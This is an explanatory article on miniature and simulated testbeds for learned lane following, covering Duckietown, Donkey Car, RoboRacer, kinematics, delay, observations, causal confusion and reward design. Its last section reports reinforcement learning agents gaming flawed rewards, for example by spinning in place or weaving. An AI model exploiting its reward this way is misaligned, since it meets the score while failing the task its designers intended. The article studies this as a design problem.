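# Small-scale simulated and physical testbeds for autonomous driving and imitation learning safety

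## Miniature cars, tracks and simulators for studying lane following

Researchers try out self-driving programs on small-scale testbeds, each made up of a model car, a miniature track, a simulator or some combination of these, together with a procedure for scoring the drives. Nearly all of these testbeds are used for lane following, which means driving along a marked lane without leaving it, usually guided by images from one forward camera. Most of the cars are 1/24 to 1/10 the size of a real one. They drive at walking or jogging pace on tracks that fit in a room.

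Cost is the main reason for working at this size. Hyldmar, He and Prorok (2019), in *A Fleet of Miniature Cars for Experiments in Cooperative Driving*, cite the University of Michigan's 32-acre Mcity test site, which cost 10 million US dollars to develop. Trials with full-size cars are also dangerous, and Li, Auerbach and Okhrin (2024), in *Autonomous Driving Small-Scale Cars*, point out that the rules for testing on public roads exclude smaller institutions. A simulator costs less than any car, but it simplifies the physics and the images. Mokhtarian, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles and Robot Swarms*, place miniature cars between simulation and full-scale experiments because they have real sensors, motors and friction, yet researchers can still repeat a run quickly.

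Li and colleagues hold that these platforms are meant for research and teaching with small cars, not for transferring techniques to full-size vehicles. Much of the work on testing and safety is more ambitious and treats a miniature car as an early stage in testing a real one.

### One time step of lane following

A driving program works in a loop, typically 20 to 30 times per second. At each time step the policy receives an observation, for instance a camera image. The policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns this observation into a driving command such as a steering angle and a speed. The motors carry out the command, the car moves a few centimetres, and the camera takes the next image from the new position. In a simulator, or on a track with a measuring system, a scoring program also records how well the step went. If that number serves to train the policy, it is the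 reward, and the sum of the rewards over a whole drive is the return:

aₜ = π(oₜ)  and  G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here oₜ is the observation at step t, π is the policy, aₜ is the command, rₜ is the reward, and G is the return of a drive that lasts T steps. The drive, or episode, ends when the car leaves the road or time runs out.

The policy can be a single network that maps pixels to motor commands, which makes the system end-to-end. In a modular system, one program finds the lane markings, another estimates how far the car is from the middle of the lane, and a controller computes the steering from that distance.

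Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy starts with roughly arbitrary commands, and the training algorithm adjusts its parameters to make commands that led to high returns more likely. This takes a great many drives, and most of the early ones end off the road, so training happens almost entirely in simulation. Simulation can run faster than real time. The Duckietown simulator described below runs at hundreds of frames per second, and at 300 frames per second, one hour of computing covers ten hours of driving with a 30-hertz camera. An ordinary model car on a physical track also has no way to measure the reward.

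Imitation learning starts from a driver who already knows the task, either a person or a program. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the policy learns to predict the driver's action from the observation by supervised learning. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, followed the usual procedure with a model car. They drove 30 laps by joystick and stored each image with the steering angle and throttle at that moment. They then trained networks to minimise the mean squared error between predicted and recorded steering, (1/N) Σ (π(oᵢ) − aᵢ)² over the N stored images. Each trained network drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

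That last step was a closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions affected the images it received next. An open-loop test only compares the policy's predictions with a recorded drive. It is quick and needs no car, but it can mislead. Suppose one policy steers two degrees too far left on one image and two degrees too far right on the next, while another steers two degrees too far left every time. Their open-loop errors have the same average size. On the track, the first car wobbles but stays in its lane, while the second drifts towards the edge, where its camera captures images that the recorded drive may not contain. For this reason, Stocco and colleagues consider prediction error on stored images a poor estimate of how a network will drive.

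### Duckietown and its simulator

Duckietown, named for its rubber ducks, is a miniature town for small robots. It began in 2016 as a university course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and has since become a common research platform. *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* (Zilly, Tani and colleagues, 2019), a report on a driving competition that used Duckietown, describes the layout. The road consists of interlocking square tiles of six types: straight road, left and right 90-degree turns, three-way and four-way intersections, and an empty tile. Written specifications fix the colour and size of the lane markings, so a loop in Montreal looks much like one in Zurich. A robot in the right-hand lane has a yellow line on its left and a white one on its right. The town also has street signs with machine-readable square tags, and traffic lights that encode their message in the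 frequency at which they blink.

Duckietown's robot, the Duckiebot, has two driven wheels, each with its own motor, and a third wheel that rolls freely in any direction. It steers by turning one driven wheel faster than the other. The 2018 version had a fish-eye camera with a 160-degree field of view and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with one gigabyte of memory. According to Duckietown's *Duckiebot (DB26-J)*, the current model keeps the wide camera and two motors but has a far more powerful computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano. It also has a motion sensor, a forward distance sensor, and wheel encoders, which measure how far each wheel has turned. Duckietown built a prototype with steered front wheels in 2020 but never sold it, according to its *Duckiebot Models*.

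Researchers have done much of their training in gym-duckietown, a simulator written in Python. The "gym" refers to OpenAI Gym, a standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated tasks. Each map is a short text file containing a grid of tiles and a list of objects such as traffic cones, buses, duck pedestrians and other Duckiebots. Maps are flat, although the graphics are three-dimensional. The supplied maps include a straight road, a small loop, a zigzag course, and loops with static obstacles or with moving pedestrians.

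Each call to the simulator's `step` function takes an action, advances the simulation by one time step, and returns the next observation, the reward and a flag for whether the episode has ended. The observation is an image of 120 by 160 pixels with three colour values per pixel, a quarter of the camera's resolution in each direction. The default reward favours driving close to the middle of the right lane and parallel to it. The simulator ends the episode when the robot strays too far from a drivable tile or exceeds a set number of steps.

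The action consists of two numbers between −1 and 1, which the documentation defines inconsistently. The Duckietown manual defines them as the inputs to the left and right wheels. *Duckietown Environments for OpenAI Gym* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Golemo and colleagues, 2018), the description that accompanies the code, defines them as forward velocity and steering angle, with positive angles to the left. The manual's example sends the action [0.1, 0.1] at every step, which would drive the robot straight ahead under the first definition and in a gentle left curve under the second. Anyone who reuses a published policy or a set of demonstrations therefore has to find out which convention applied.

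Gym-duckietown belongs to "daffy", an older generation of software that no longer receives updates, according to Duckietown's *New Software Release*. Its successor, the Duckiematrix, runs on the Unity game engine. Duckietown's *Simulation and the Duckiematrix* describes a structure that most driving simulators share in some form. An engine computes how objects move, and a renderer draws the world and produces the simulated camera images. The two can run on different computers, and a world can have several renderers or none. The robots attached to this world may be virtual or physical. A virtual Duckiebot runs the same software as the real one, so a program written for one needs little change to run on the other.

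### Other platforms

The Duckiebot's main limitation is that it does not steer like a car. The other widely used platforms do, and they differ in sensors, price and the experiments they suit. The table's prices for Donkey Car and RoboRacer come from Li and colleagues.

| Platform | Scale | Steering | Main source of observations | Onboard computer | Price in US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duckiebot (DB26-J) | no fixed scale | two driven wheels | camera | Jetson Orin Nano | 749 |
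| Donkey Car | 1:16 or 1:10 | front wheels | camera | Raspberry Pi or Jetson Nano | 350 |
| RoboRacer, formerly F1TENTH | 1:10 | front wheels | laser range scanner | Nvidia Jetson | 3,800 |
| AWS DeepRacer | 1:18 | front wheels | camera | Intel Atom board | withdrawn from sale |
| Cambridge Minicar | 1:24 | front wheels | motion capture in the room | Raspberry Pi Zero W | 76 |

Donkey Car is an open design that hobbyists and students build from a radio-controlled car. Its strength is imitation learning, and its software covers driving by hand, training and testing. The Unity-based *Donkey Simulator* provides "virtual hardware" for the same steps. Stocco and colleagues chose Donkey Car to compare simulated with physical tests because it supports both. The project is still active. In spring 2026, the University of Tartu used the cars in a course where students trained them to avoid obstacles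 or give way to a car from the right. The university warns that the trained models are quite sensitive to light. A 2026 University of Florida preprint introduced TEACar, an open racing platform modeled on Donkey Car with upgraded mechanics, electronics and software.

F1TENTH, renamed RoboRacer, is a faster platform with a different sensor. *Advancing Autonomous Racing* (Charles, Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2025) describes a four-wheel-drive model chassis with a two-dimensional lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances in one horizontal plane. Many RoboRacer programs therefore follow walls instead of painted lines. The standard simulator, F1TENTH Gym, is also two-dimensional and has no camera, so a camera-based lane follower needs one of the three-dimensional alternatives, such as AutoDRIVE. RoboRacer has the most active competitions of these platforms. *#README* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports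 that about 200 people and 30 teams came to the 27th race in June 2026, the largest so far. Its time trials counted the fastest lap and the number of consecutive laps without a crash. Penn xLab's *Events* lists a 30th race in Boston in September 2026.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) built DeepRacer by combining a small camera car with a racing simulator in its cloud, so that users could train a reinforcement learning policy online and download it to the car. Over 560,000 people took part in its racing league in six years, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *The end of an era* (2025), which covers the last championship, held in December 2024. AWS closed the hosted service on December 15, 2025, and Amazon's shop no longer sells the cars. An open-source version is still available, and AWS's *Overview* (2026) describes how customers can install it in their own cloud accounts, train policies, race them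 virtually and load them onto cars they already own. The published DeepRacer results are still reproducible in principle, though a laboratory without a car would have to find a second-hand one or adapt another chassis.

Laboratories with many cars study how vehicles affect one another. Hyldmar and colleagues built 16 Cambridge Minicars and ran them on a U-shaped two-lane motorway of about 16 metres. The cars do almost no computing themselves. Cameras on the room's walls track reflective markers on each car 100 times per second, a workstation computes all the commands, and the cars receive them by radio. This removes perception from the experiment, so the testbed is better suited to studying traffic than camera-based driving. The researchers had to adapt a standard lane-changing model for the physical cars. The model treats a lane change as instantaneous, but a real car needs time to cross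 over, so they added an extra safety distance and made following cars react to a vehicle that was halfway between lanes. The Minicar's designs and code are public, and Mokhtarian and colleagues included it among the nine testbeds they examined closely in 2024, out of 23 in their online comparison.

### From student competitions to digital twins

Student competitions with self-driving model cars predate all of these platforms. The Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany founded the Carolo-Cup in 2008, shortly after the DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest for full-size driverless cars organised by the US military's research agency. Teams built their own 1:10 cars. In the lane-following task, they had three minutes to drive as many laps as possible on an unknown track with white markings on black ground, with a penalty in metres for leaving the track. In *From a Competition for Self-Driving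 Miniature Cars to a Standardized Experimental Platform*, Berger (2014) analysed five years of results. Among the teams that competed regularly, the median speed in 2013 was 1.59 metres per second and the best was 2.17. With obstacles on the track, the median fell by half, to 0.78. Berger also adapted a simulation environment written for a full-size car to a miniature, whereas most people hope to transfer results from miniatures to full-size cars.

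These teams lacked a common car and a common road. Duckietown supplied both in 2016, and Li and colleagues report that publications on small cars rose markedly from about that year, when several other university platforms also appeared. Learned driving then became the main interest. For the first AI Driving Olympics in 2018, Zilly and colleagues gave competitors a classical lane detector and ready-made starting programs for reinforcement learning and imitation learning. The imitation learning programs were trained on 17 hours of recorded driving.

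The most recent development is the digital twin, a simulated copy of one particular car and track. Stocco and colleagues built an early one by importing a high-resolution photograph of their real track into Unity and matching the simulated camera to the physical camera in height, field of view and frame rate. By 2026, digital twins had become standard equipment. The Duckiematrix provides them for Duckietown's robots, and AutoDRIVE Ecosystem's *RoboRacer Sim Racing League @ ICRA 2026* announced the fifth season of a purely virtual league where teams race a twin of the RoboRacer car.

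### How the two types of car move

Every simulator needs a rule for where the car will be after a command. For a two-wheeled robot such as the Duckiebot the simplest rule follows from geometry. Let v_L and v_R be the speeds of the left and right wheels, b the distance between them, (x, y) the robot's position and θ its heading. A dot marks the rate of change:

v = (v_R + v_L) / 2

ẋ = v cos θ,  ẏ = v sin θ,  θ̇ = (v_R − v_L) / b

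The robot drives straight when both wheels turn at the same speed in the same direction. When they turn at the same speed in opposite directions, the forward speed v is zero and the robot turns on the spot, which an ordinary car cannot do.

For a car with steered front wheels, Hyldmar and colleagues use the bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one wheel on the car's centre line. With v as the forward speed, ψ as the steering angle and L as the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles:

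ẋ = v cos θ,  ẏ = v sin θ,  θ̇ = (v / L) tan ψ

A car with wheelbase L that holds its steering angle ψ drives a circle of radius L / tan ψ. It has to move forward to turn, and its largest steering angle sets the tightest curve it can take. The constant two-degree error in the open-loop example would put the Minicar, which has a wheelbase of 12.2 centimetres, on a circle of about 3.5 metres radius. If nothing corrects the error, the car is 28 centimetres off its line after 1.4 metres of travel, enough to carry it from the middle of a 52-centimetre track over the edge.

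Both models assume that the wheels roll without slipping and that the car reaches the commanded speed and steering angle instantly. Neither assumption holds on a real floor. At the Minicar's maximum steering angle of 18 degrees, the bicycle model gives a turning radius of 37.5 centimetres, but Hyldmar and colleagues report 56 centimetres. Tyre slip, play in the steering linkage or a different way of measuring the radius could each explain part of the difference. A simulator that used only the bicycle model would let the simulated car take tighter curves than the physical car can.

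Motor lag is easy to simulate roughly. A common approximation is v̇ = (v_command − v) / τ, where the time constant τ is the time the motor takes to close about 63 per cent of the gap between its current and commanded speeds. The battery is harder to simulate, because a throttle command usually sets a share of the available voltage rather than a speed. Stocco and colleagues recharged their Donkey Car whenever its battery fell below 11.8 volts, from a maximum of 12.7, because the car drove worse below that level. If speed were proportional to voltage, the same throttle setting would give 7 per cent less speed at 11.8 volts than at 12.7.

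Individual robots also differ. If a Duckiebot's right wheel turns 5 per cent faster than its left for the same input, a command to drive straight sends it in a circle with a radius of about twenty times the distance between the wheels, or two metres for wheels ten centimetres apart. Vincent Mai, a finalist in the 2018 competition, had raised the motor settings on a Duckiebot at home to gain speed, but found that they did not transfer to the robot used at the event. Gym-duckietown can simulate such miscalibrated robots. Duckietown later replaced the simulator's motion model with one closer to the physical robot and advised users to retrain or retest their policies.

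### Delay between image and movement

The equations also leave out the time between the moment the camera takes an image and the moment the wheels respond to it. Stocco and colleagues' Donkey Car drove at up to 1.4 metres per second on a track 52 centimetres wide. A delay of 50 milliseconds, about the interval between two frames at their camera's 21 frames per second, then corresponds to

1.4 m/s × 0.05 s = 0.07 m,

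or 7 centimetres of travel. Most of that distance is along the road and not across it. If the car points 20 degrees away from the direction of the lane, it moves 2.4 centimetres sideways in that time, and from the middle of the track it has 26 centimetres to spare. A single late command is therefore harmless. The difficulty is that every command is late. The policy always corrects for a position that the car has already left, so it keeps steering back after the car has returned to the line, overshoots, and begins to weave. Higher speed makes this worse in direct proportion.

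The delay has several sources, and the neural network may be the smallest. At the 2018 finals, the competitors' programs ran on a PC that exchanged images and commands with the Duckiebots over Wi-Fi, which added transmission time in both directions. Standard reinforcement learning ignores these delays and assumes that the world does not change while the policy computes. This assumption is true in a simulator that waits for each command.

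In *Testing Real-Time Reinforcement Learning in Duckiematrix*, a student project, Gagné-Labelle, Sasseville and Bosteels (2025) tested how well policies drive when the car keeps moving while they choose an action. Their network took an average of 0.4 milliseconds to choose, so they added artificial delays of between 0.01 and 1 second. At 0.1 seconds, a conventionally trained policy lasted the full 2,000 steps but had a return of about −2. A second policy, which also received its own previous command as part of the observation, had a return of about 12. Knowing the last command lets a policy anticipate where the car will be once the next one takes effect. At a delay of one second, both policies failed within about ten steps. However, both scored higher at half a second than at any shorter delay, which Gagné-Labelle and colleagues could not explain, and they trained for only 200 episodes per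 setting. Including the previous command helped at every delay at which the policies learned to drive, and this finding is more credible than any exact threshold at which driving becomes impossible.

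## What the learning agent sees

Before a camera image reaches a lane-following policy, a short program usually crops, shrinks and rescales it, and often adds earlier images or sensor readings. More training cannot recover information that this program discards.

### From camera frame to observation

A Duckiebot's camera frames are 640 by 480 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 921,600 numbers each. The first step is usually to crop the top. In *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control*, Kalapos, Gór and colleagues (2020) trained a policy in the Duckietown simulator and then used it to drive a physical Duckiebot. They cropped the top third of each frame, which mainly shows sky. A road on a flat floor never appears above the horizon, so a lane follower doesn't need that part of the image, and cropping it removes windows, posters and people that the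 policy might otherwise learn to steer by. A policy that has to obey traffic lights could not use the same crop.

Next, the program shrinks the image. At 160 by 120 pixels, the full frame contains 57,600 numbers, a sixteenth of the original, or 38,400 without its top third. A smaller image needs a smaller network and less computing but loses fine detail. A lane marking four pixels wide becomes one pixel wide, and a distant marking two pixels wide blends with the road into a pixel of intermediate colour.

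Normalisation then rescales the colour values from whole numbers between 0 and 255 to the range 0 to 1. This removes no information and makes the network easier to train. It causes trouble only when training and driving use different ranges, because a network trained on values up to 1 fails on values up to 255. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Following*, a Duckietown project, Asfaw, Bertoin and Guillet (2025) list image normalisation, lighting and surface textures among the differences between simulator and robot that they had to deal with.

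The last step, frame stacking, adds information. Kalapos and colleagues shrank their cropped images to 84 by 84 pixels and joined the three most recent ones into one observation of 84 × 84 × 9 = 63,504 numbers.

### What a single image leaves out

An image of a car in the middle of its lane looks the same whether the car is parked or moving at full speed. Two images show how far it has moved, and three show whether it is speeding up. If x is the position along the road and Δt the time between frames, then approximately

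v = (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) / Δt  and  a = (xₜ − 2xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₂) / Δt²

The network has to infer these quantities from small shifts in the markings between images. Kalapos and colleagues' simulated robot covered 7.1 metres in 15 seconds. At that speed and 30 frames per second, it would move about 3 centimetres between the first and last image of a stack. On a straight road, the unbroken white line looks the same after that distance, so the network has to detect motion from the dashes of the yellow line.

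A sensor can supply the speed directly. In *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025), the policy for a Duckiebot receives the camera image and the robot's forward speed and turning rate.

Delay is harder to observe, because an image doesn't show when it was taken. *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer, 2026) reports a median delay of 59.5 milliseconds between image capture and movement on its model car, but one command in twenty took longer than 118.7 milliseconds. A policy can estimate the delay only if it has access to its recent commands and can observe when they take effect.

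Even with a 160-degree lens, the camera gave Kalapos and colleagues' policy no information about vehicles beside or behind it, and the policy had no memory of past observations. They therefore did not attempt overtaking and trained the policy to slow down and follow the vehicle ahead. A recurrent network, which carries a summary of past observations from step to step, can retain information about a car that has dropped out of view, but not about one that was never in view.

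### Pixels, codes, range scans and exact positions

The choice of observation is partly a choice of how much the policy must work out for itself.

| Observation | Numbers per time step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Three stacked colour images of 84 × 84 pixels | 63,504 | policy must find the relevant pixels |
| Learned code for one image | about 100 | may omit the lane lines |
| Three range scans of 20 beams, with speed | 63 | painted markings are invisible |
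| Distance from lane centre and heading error | 2 | exact values exist only in a simulator |

A reinforcement learning agent that sees raw pixels must learn which of tens of thousands of numbers matter from a single reward per step. Many projects therefore train an autoencoder first. Its encoder network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and its decoder network rebuilds the image from the code. Training minimises the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, and requires neither a reward nor a driver. The policy then receives codes instead of images. Asfaw and colleagues trained a steering policy on a sequence of such codes in gym-duckietown, but the Duckiebot's own computer was too weak to run the result, so they had to divide the processing between machines.

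Results with learned codes are mixed. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018) describes the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a full-size car. With an autoencoder, the policy learned to drive a 250-metre road after 11 training episodes, far fewer than with raw pixels. *Learning to Drive (L2D) as a Low-Cost Benchmark for Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also used codes on a physical Donkey Car, after raw images had proved difficult in simulation. However, in *Learning to Drive with Reinforcement Learning and Variational Autoencoders*, a student project in the Duckietown simulator, Kucharski compressed images of 12,288 numbers into codes of 100 and found no improvement in ten trials on a straight road. Kucharski suspected that the road was too easy for the codes to help, but did not try them on curves, which the policy trained on raw images never learned to take.

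An autoencoder's training weights every pixel equally, and a lane line covers few pixels. Even with more training, the code can therefore reproduce the walls and floor well but lose the line.

Laser range scans contain only distances, so they avoid most problems with colour and lighting. *F1tenth Autonomous Racing With Offline Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2024) reduces a scan of 1,080 points to 20 beams, adds the car's speed, and stacks the past two observations on the current one. The beams are about 14 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of half a metre at a distance of two metres from the car, wide enough for a narrow obstacle to go undetected.

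The exact position in the lane is the most compact observation and a useful benchmark for the others. Kalapos and colleagues wrote a conventional controller that read the simulated robot's position and heading directly. In 15 seconds it covered 7.6 metres, compared with 7.1 for the camera policy and 7.0 for a person steering with arrow keys. The controller and the camera policy deviated sideways by the same amount. The controller was tuned by hand and the comparison covered only five drives, but the result suggests that three small images contain nearly everything needed to follow a lane on an empty simulated road.

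### Information that exists only in the simulator

A policy trained with the car's exact lane position as input cannot run on an ordinary model car, which cannot measure that position. A lane detector or a tracking system in the room can estimate the position, but the estimate contains errors and arrives late, and the policy was not trained to handle either. Exact positions can still be used to compute the reward, because the car does not need the reward while it drives.

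Problems can also arise when only the teacher has the extra information. In a method called Learning by Cheating, which *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) summarises, a first policy learns to drive with access to the exact layout of the scene. A second policy, the student, then learns from camera images to imitate the first. This separates learning to control the car from learning to interpret images, but the teacher may react to something that the student's images do not show. Let z be the hidden information, o the student's observation and a(o, z) the teacher's action. A student that minimises squared error learns the average

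π(o) = Σ_z p(z | o) a(o, z)

Suppose a building hides a stopped robot in one out of ten otherwise identical situations. The teacher knows where the robot is and stops for it, but drives at 0.5 metres per second in the other nine. The student learns to drive at the average speed, 0.45 metres per second, every time, so it is slightly too slow on a clear road and still hits the robot. More demonstrations do not help, because the average stays the same. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance the imitation gap.

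One remedy is to restrict the teacher's inputs. *LEAD* (2025), a study of simulated full-size driving, does this so that the teacher relies less on things outside the student's sensor coverage. The teacher may drive less well as a result, but its actions are easier to imitate. *RAIL* (2026) also aims for teachers that suit their students, and tests the approach in simulated tasks where the student cannot make up for its limited inputs by itself.

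Memory is another remedy. *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning* (2025) describes students that infer hidden physical properties of the simulation from their recent observations. The same idea could work for a Duckiebot with one fast wheel, since the robot pulls to one side within a second. Memory could not reveal another robot behind a building.

### The field-of-view test

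The lens determines what the camera captures before any preprocessing. Couto and colleagues tested its effect by running the same policy with two simulated lenses in a digital twin of their car and its 3.2 by 2.8 metre printed road mat. The mean cross-track error, the car's distance from the line it should follow, was 35.6 centimetres with a 58-degree field of view and 3.3 centimetres with a 120-degree field of view. Average errors on individual routes ranged from 25 to 53 centimetres with the narrow lens, with peaks above one metre, and from 3.1 to 3.5 centimetres with the wide lens.

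Geometry is a plausible explanation. If these are horizontal angles, a line 15 centimetres to the side of a forward-facing camera is visible through the narrow lens only from 27 centimetres ahead, but through the wide lens from 9 centimetres. In a tight bend, the inner line can fall entirely outside the narrow lens's view. However, the wide lens shows distant markings less sharply because it spreads the same 160 pixels over twice the angle.

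The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Couto and colleagues' compact policy drove the physical car, which has the narrow lens, with a mean error of 6.1 centimetres. The error in the twin with nominally the same lens was almost six times as large, so the narrow view alone cannot explain it. The twin's unfamiliar images probably contributed, because making them look more like real ones cut a policy's error from 28.0 to 13.1 centimetres in another test. Couto and colleagues have not yet fitted a wider lens to the physical car, where distortion at the edges could matter. They also tested only one policy and two angles, so the results cannot show where the benefit levels off or whether other networks would share it.

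In a different task, indoor navigation, a wider lens greatly reduced the success rate. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) tested a policy trained with fields of view between 80 and 100 degrees. It kept 71 per cent of its usual success rate at 60 degrees but only 23 per cent at 120, even though it received the camera's properties as an input. A policy may be unable to use the extra information a wide view can provide if the images differ too much from those it trained on.

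### Irrelevant cues and causal confusion

Giving the agent more information can make it drive worse, even when the information is accurate. A policy learns whatever helps it predict the right action in training, including cues that have nothing to do with the road. For example, if every left bend on a track lies in front of the same red cupboard, the policy can learn to steer left when it sees the cupboard, which stops working if someone moves the cupboard.

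de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a subtler case. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives by itself, nobody has pressed the brake, the light stays off, and the car does not stop for a pedestrian. A network trained with the dashboard covered has to learn from the pedestrian instead.

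De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect from the dashboard example in experiments. In several simulated control tasks and video games, they added the previous action to the observation. In Pong, they drew it as a small symbol on the screen. The network with this information predicted held-out demonstrations better than the one without it, but scored worse when it played. They also cite earlier results from driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where a policy that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded actions better than one without them, but drove only 54 per cent as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

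Lane following is prone to the same mistake, because steering changes little from one frame to the next. If the driver makes a noticeable change in one frame out of twenty, a policy that repeats the last command is right 95 per cent of the time on recorded drives. On the track, that policy starts with straight wheels, keeps them straight, and leaves the road at the first bend. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Stacked frames can cause it even without a record of past commands, because the movement between two images reveals how the car was steering. A sensor that measures the rate of turning reveals this more directly.

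This seems to contradict Gagné-Labelle and colleagues' delay experiments, where the previous command improved driving. The results differ because their policies were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a policy that copies its previous command soon leaves the road and receives a low return. Behavioural cloning never tests the policy's own driving during training, so it doesn't penalise this copying.

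To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of the input factors, then tried different subsets. They compared the returns when the network drove, or asked the expert what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions. They could not have identified the causes from recorded demonstrations alone, because the brake light and the braking always occur together in them.

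The problem persists in newer methods. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied robot arms that need a memory, for example to enter a seven-digit code on buttons. Policies trained to predict 50 future actions at once instead of 10 depended less on misleading patterns in the history, but still depended on them. Training the network explicitly to count the buttons it had pressed made it count better on the expert's recordings but much worse on its own attempts, and its success rate fell from 56 to 19 per cent. The paper concludes that the demonstrations cover too few of the possible histories, and that better training objectives cannot make up for this. Its solution is to give the policy only a few key moments from the past, such as each press of a button.

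### Attribution maps as a diagnosis

An attribution map assigns each pixel a number for its contribution to the policy's command. Overlaid on the image as bright and dark areas, the map can show that a policy relies on something irrelevant, such as a cupboard. Kalapos and colleagues found high values on the lane markings, as desired, in both simulated and real images.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, built a map that includes a test of itself. They trained a second network to produce a mask m for each image s, with values between 0 and 1, by minimising

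½ ‖π(m ⊙ s) − π(s)‖² + α Σ m

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each pixel by its mask value. The first term keeps the policy's command the same for the masked image, and the second makes the mask as small as possible. With a larger α, only the most important regions remain. In Duckietown, these were the inner edges of the two lane lines, close to the robot.

Shi and colleagues trained their policy on one simulated map and tested it on ten. On some unfamiliar maps it got stuck at a left bend surrounded by grass and a lake, where the masks showed that it had shifted from relying on the white line to relying on the scenery. On nine of the ten maps, the policy earned a higher return with masked images than with complete ones. The returns are better evidence than the mask images, because they show that removing the background changed how the robot drove.

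In *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared attribution maps for three Duckietown policies in simulation and on a physical robot. The policy that drove farthest also had the maps most clearly concentrated on the lane and its borders. However, this was partly a result of its training, which penalised attribution outside the regions that influenced an earlier policy. Yao and colleagues caution that a plausible map does not guarantee successful control.

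High attention to part of an image can also be misleading. In *Discrete-WAM* (2026), a policy for full-size cars showed persistently high attention to the sky. When the researchers masked the upper part of the image, attention moved to lane markings, vehicles and signs. Given only the upper part, the policy still planned plausible but less accurate routes. The researchers concluded that the network mostly used the sky region to store general information, and that the sky itself was not a strong cause of its decisions.

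Maps are least useful against the copycat problem. A policy that estimates its speed from two stacked frames and one that copies its previous steering may both depend on the lane lines in the older frame, so their maps would look alike. Changing the input is more informative, but *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) argues that if a false cue accompanies the true one in every environment, neither the training data nor the policy's sensitivity to changes can distinguish them. Its method therefore uses outside knowledge of physics to flag any object that strongly affects the planned route without a physical reason.

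Attribution may still work as a warning signal. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) measured how heavily three planners for full-size cars depended on small parts of their six camera views. These measures correlated with errors in the planned path and helped predict collisions, including on scenes not used to develop them. Each attribution map requires many runs of the planner, so the method is too slow to monitor a moving car.

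## What the learning agent is rewarded for

The reward is the only definition of good driving that a reinforcement learning agent receives. Training reinforces any behaviour that raises the return, so if the reward formula happens to give a high return for parking, spinning or crashing, the robot can learn to do that. Asfaw and colleagues list this kind of reward exploitation among the difficulties of their Duckietown project.

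### The default reward in Duckietown

In gym-duckietown, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues base the default reward on a smooth curve along the middle of the right lane. Freedberg, Tjanaka and Zhao, in *Taxicab*, a student project from 2020, write this reward as

r = v cos θ − 10 d

where v is the robot's speed, θ is the angle between its motion and the curve, and d is its distance from the curve. A robot that leaves the road receives −1,000 and the episode ends. The simulator also calculates a penalty for coming too close to another vehicle, which plays no part on an empty road.

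The first term rewards speed only in the direction of the lane. It is zero for a parked robot and negative for one that drives the wrong way. The second term subtracts points for every centimetre between the robot and the curve. At 0.3 metres per second, a well-aligned robot gains 0.3 points per step from the first term but loses them all if it is 3 centimetres off the curve. A robot parked on the curve scores zero, so standing still there scores better than driving at that speed until the policy can keep the robot within 3 centimetres of the curve.

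A robot that turns on the spot has no forward speed, so it scores the same as a parked one. Freedberg and colleagues' first agent trained for 200,000 steps on a town map with intersections and ended up spinning in circles. Their second agent, with a network better suited to images, trained for 36,000 steps on a straight road of four tiles. It moved forward a little and then swung left and right, although it had sometimes reached the end of the road during training. Lim and Tran, in *Project Report on Visual Autonomous Navigation*, found that the default reward gave their agents no incentive to move forward, and some ended up rotating. They wrote a new reward based on orientation and distance from the lane centre. It kept the robot in the right lane, but only after very long training, as even ten million steps brought minimal progress.

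A faulty reward and unsuccessful training can produce the same bad driving. One way to tell them apart is to calculate the return of a drive that the designer considers good. Freedberg and colleagues sent the robot straight ahead at full speed along a straight road of 36 tiles, without a learned policy, and recorded a return of about 6,800. Their best trained policy reached 3,153 on the same road. On that road, at least, proper driving earned the higher return, and training failed to produce it. Both returns exceed what the reward formula allows at the speeds they assumed, which is at most 1 point per step, or 1,000 per episode. Their program probably rescaled the reward.

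### Weaving, edge-hugging and creeping

Wiggers and Visser (2022), in *Learning to drive fast on a DuckieTown highway*, compare three lane-following rewards from the literature. The simplest is v cos θ. It has no term for position, so a car that drives parallel to the lane along its very edge earns as much as one in the middle. The second is v (cos θ − d), which corrects this but gives a parked car zero wherever it stands. Wiggers and Visser's own version is

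r = cos θ − d − 0.1

The reward could leave out speed because the car, an Nvidia JetRacer with steered front wheels, drove at a fixed speed and the policy chose only the steering angle. The fixed speed prevented the car from stopping, but it still weaved from side to side on straight roads and often entered the next bend badly positioned.

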